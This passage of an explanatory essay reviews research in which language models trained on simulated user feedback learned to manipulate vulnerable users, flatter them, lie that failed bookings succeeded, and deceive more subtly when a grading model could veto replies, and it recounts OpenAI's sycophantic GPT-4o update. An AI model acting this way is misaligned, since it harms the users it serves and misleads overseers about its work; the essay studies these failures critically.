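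Two of these differences make the experiments a mild test of what could go wrong, since the AI couldn't edit the judge or query it in private. It still became highly manipulative through conversation alone. Freezing the judge therefore isn't enough to prevent manipulation, as Farquhar and colleagues also found when their loan-summarising model swayed a frozen copy of itself. MONA would remove the AI's reason to change a user in one turn for a better rating in the next, but it wouldn't help in the single-turn settings, where the AI is rewarded for its immediate reply.

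The finding about vulnerable users also matters more for a modelled human. Williams and colleagues point out that a company's paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the AI usually knows nothing about the rater judging it. It can use only tricks that work on raters in general. By contrast, an agent that consults a detailed model of Alice knows her as well as its data allows, and the detail that makes the model's answers accurate also reveals which arguments she can't resist.

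### Objections and replies

One criticism is that the researchers built the result into the simulation. They told the simulator that some users want encouragement, and the AI learned to encourage them. The booking software also failed every time, and risky actions in the advice setting always led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, without estimating how common it would be. They add that it could emerge even if only a small minority of real users gave feedback like this. They list reasons to expect such a minority: people like having their views confirmed, give ratings before any harm is apparent, and often can't see what a chatbot has done.

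The reply seems adequate to show that the incentive exists, though that hardly needed an experiment. The results that the instructions didn't dictate are more informative. Safety training failed within a few rounds, the AI distinguished vulnerable users from others by cues as irrelevant as a favourite colour, and the veto led to subtler deception. These results don't measure how often real users would reward harmful replies.

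The models were all small by current standards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is far weaker than current systems, and the largest model tested, a version of Google's Gemma-2, had 27 billion parameters. The same harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models of three sizes, so it wasn't peculiar to Llama. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but a more capable model may also have safety training that is harder to undo, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where one might expect slower and more elaborate manipulation, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm.

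Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded most of the harm. When the researchers removed the notes about gullibility, it often stopped counting encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful. They estimate that even a model that misbehaved every time would have had a measured rate of at most about 90%. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the vetoes, so behaviour too subtle for it to veto might also have been too subtle for it to grade, though it was prompted to check for specific faults when grading, such as steering a user away from booking. The vetoes may therefore have worked even less well than the figures suggest. The published transcripts leave little doubt about the harm in the worst cases.

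Williams and colleagues didn't experiment on real users, because repeatedly releasing such models to the public would be expensive and, in these settings, probably unethical. They instead cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that ordinary training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the claim that such training can produce deception that works on people, but it covered factual and coding questions, not the more personal kinds of manipulation.

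### Simulator quirks and real people

An AI trained on a simulated user might learn to manipulate in ways that would work on a person, or just learn what this particular simulator responds well to. The favourite-colour experiment is an example of the second, since the link between red and a taste for bad advice existed only in the researchers' design. Lying about a booking is more likely to work on people, because a real customer can't see the error message either. The therapy results are harder to classify because the AI and the simulated user started as copies of the same small model, so some of the flattery may work better on that model than on a person.

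One way to tell whether an agent has learned to exploit a simulator's quirks or to handle people in general is to change the simulator, as in the *LOGIGEN* experiment from the opening section. The agent trained with an unvaried simulator eventually did worse with a different one, which suggests that it was exploiting quirks, but the experiment didn't look for manipulation. Simulated people also overreact to slanted wording, so an AI could learn to rely on slants that would hardly affect a real person.

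Feedback from real users caused a related problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

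The episode shows that the pressure Williams and colleagues simulated exists in a commercial product, and that ordinary checks can miss the resulting behavior. It doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice, since it was directed at users in general and many of them complained publicly. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, far fewer people would have seen it, and they would have been the ones giving it a thumbs-up.
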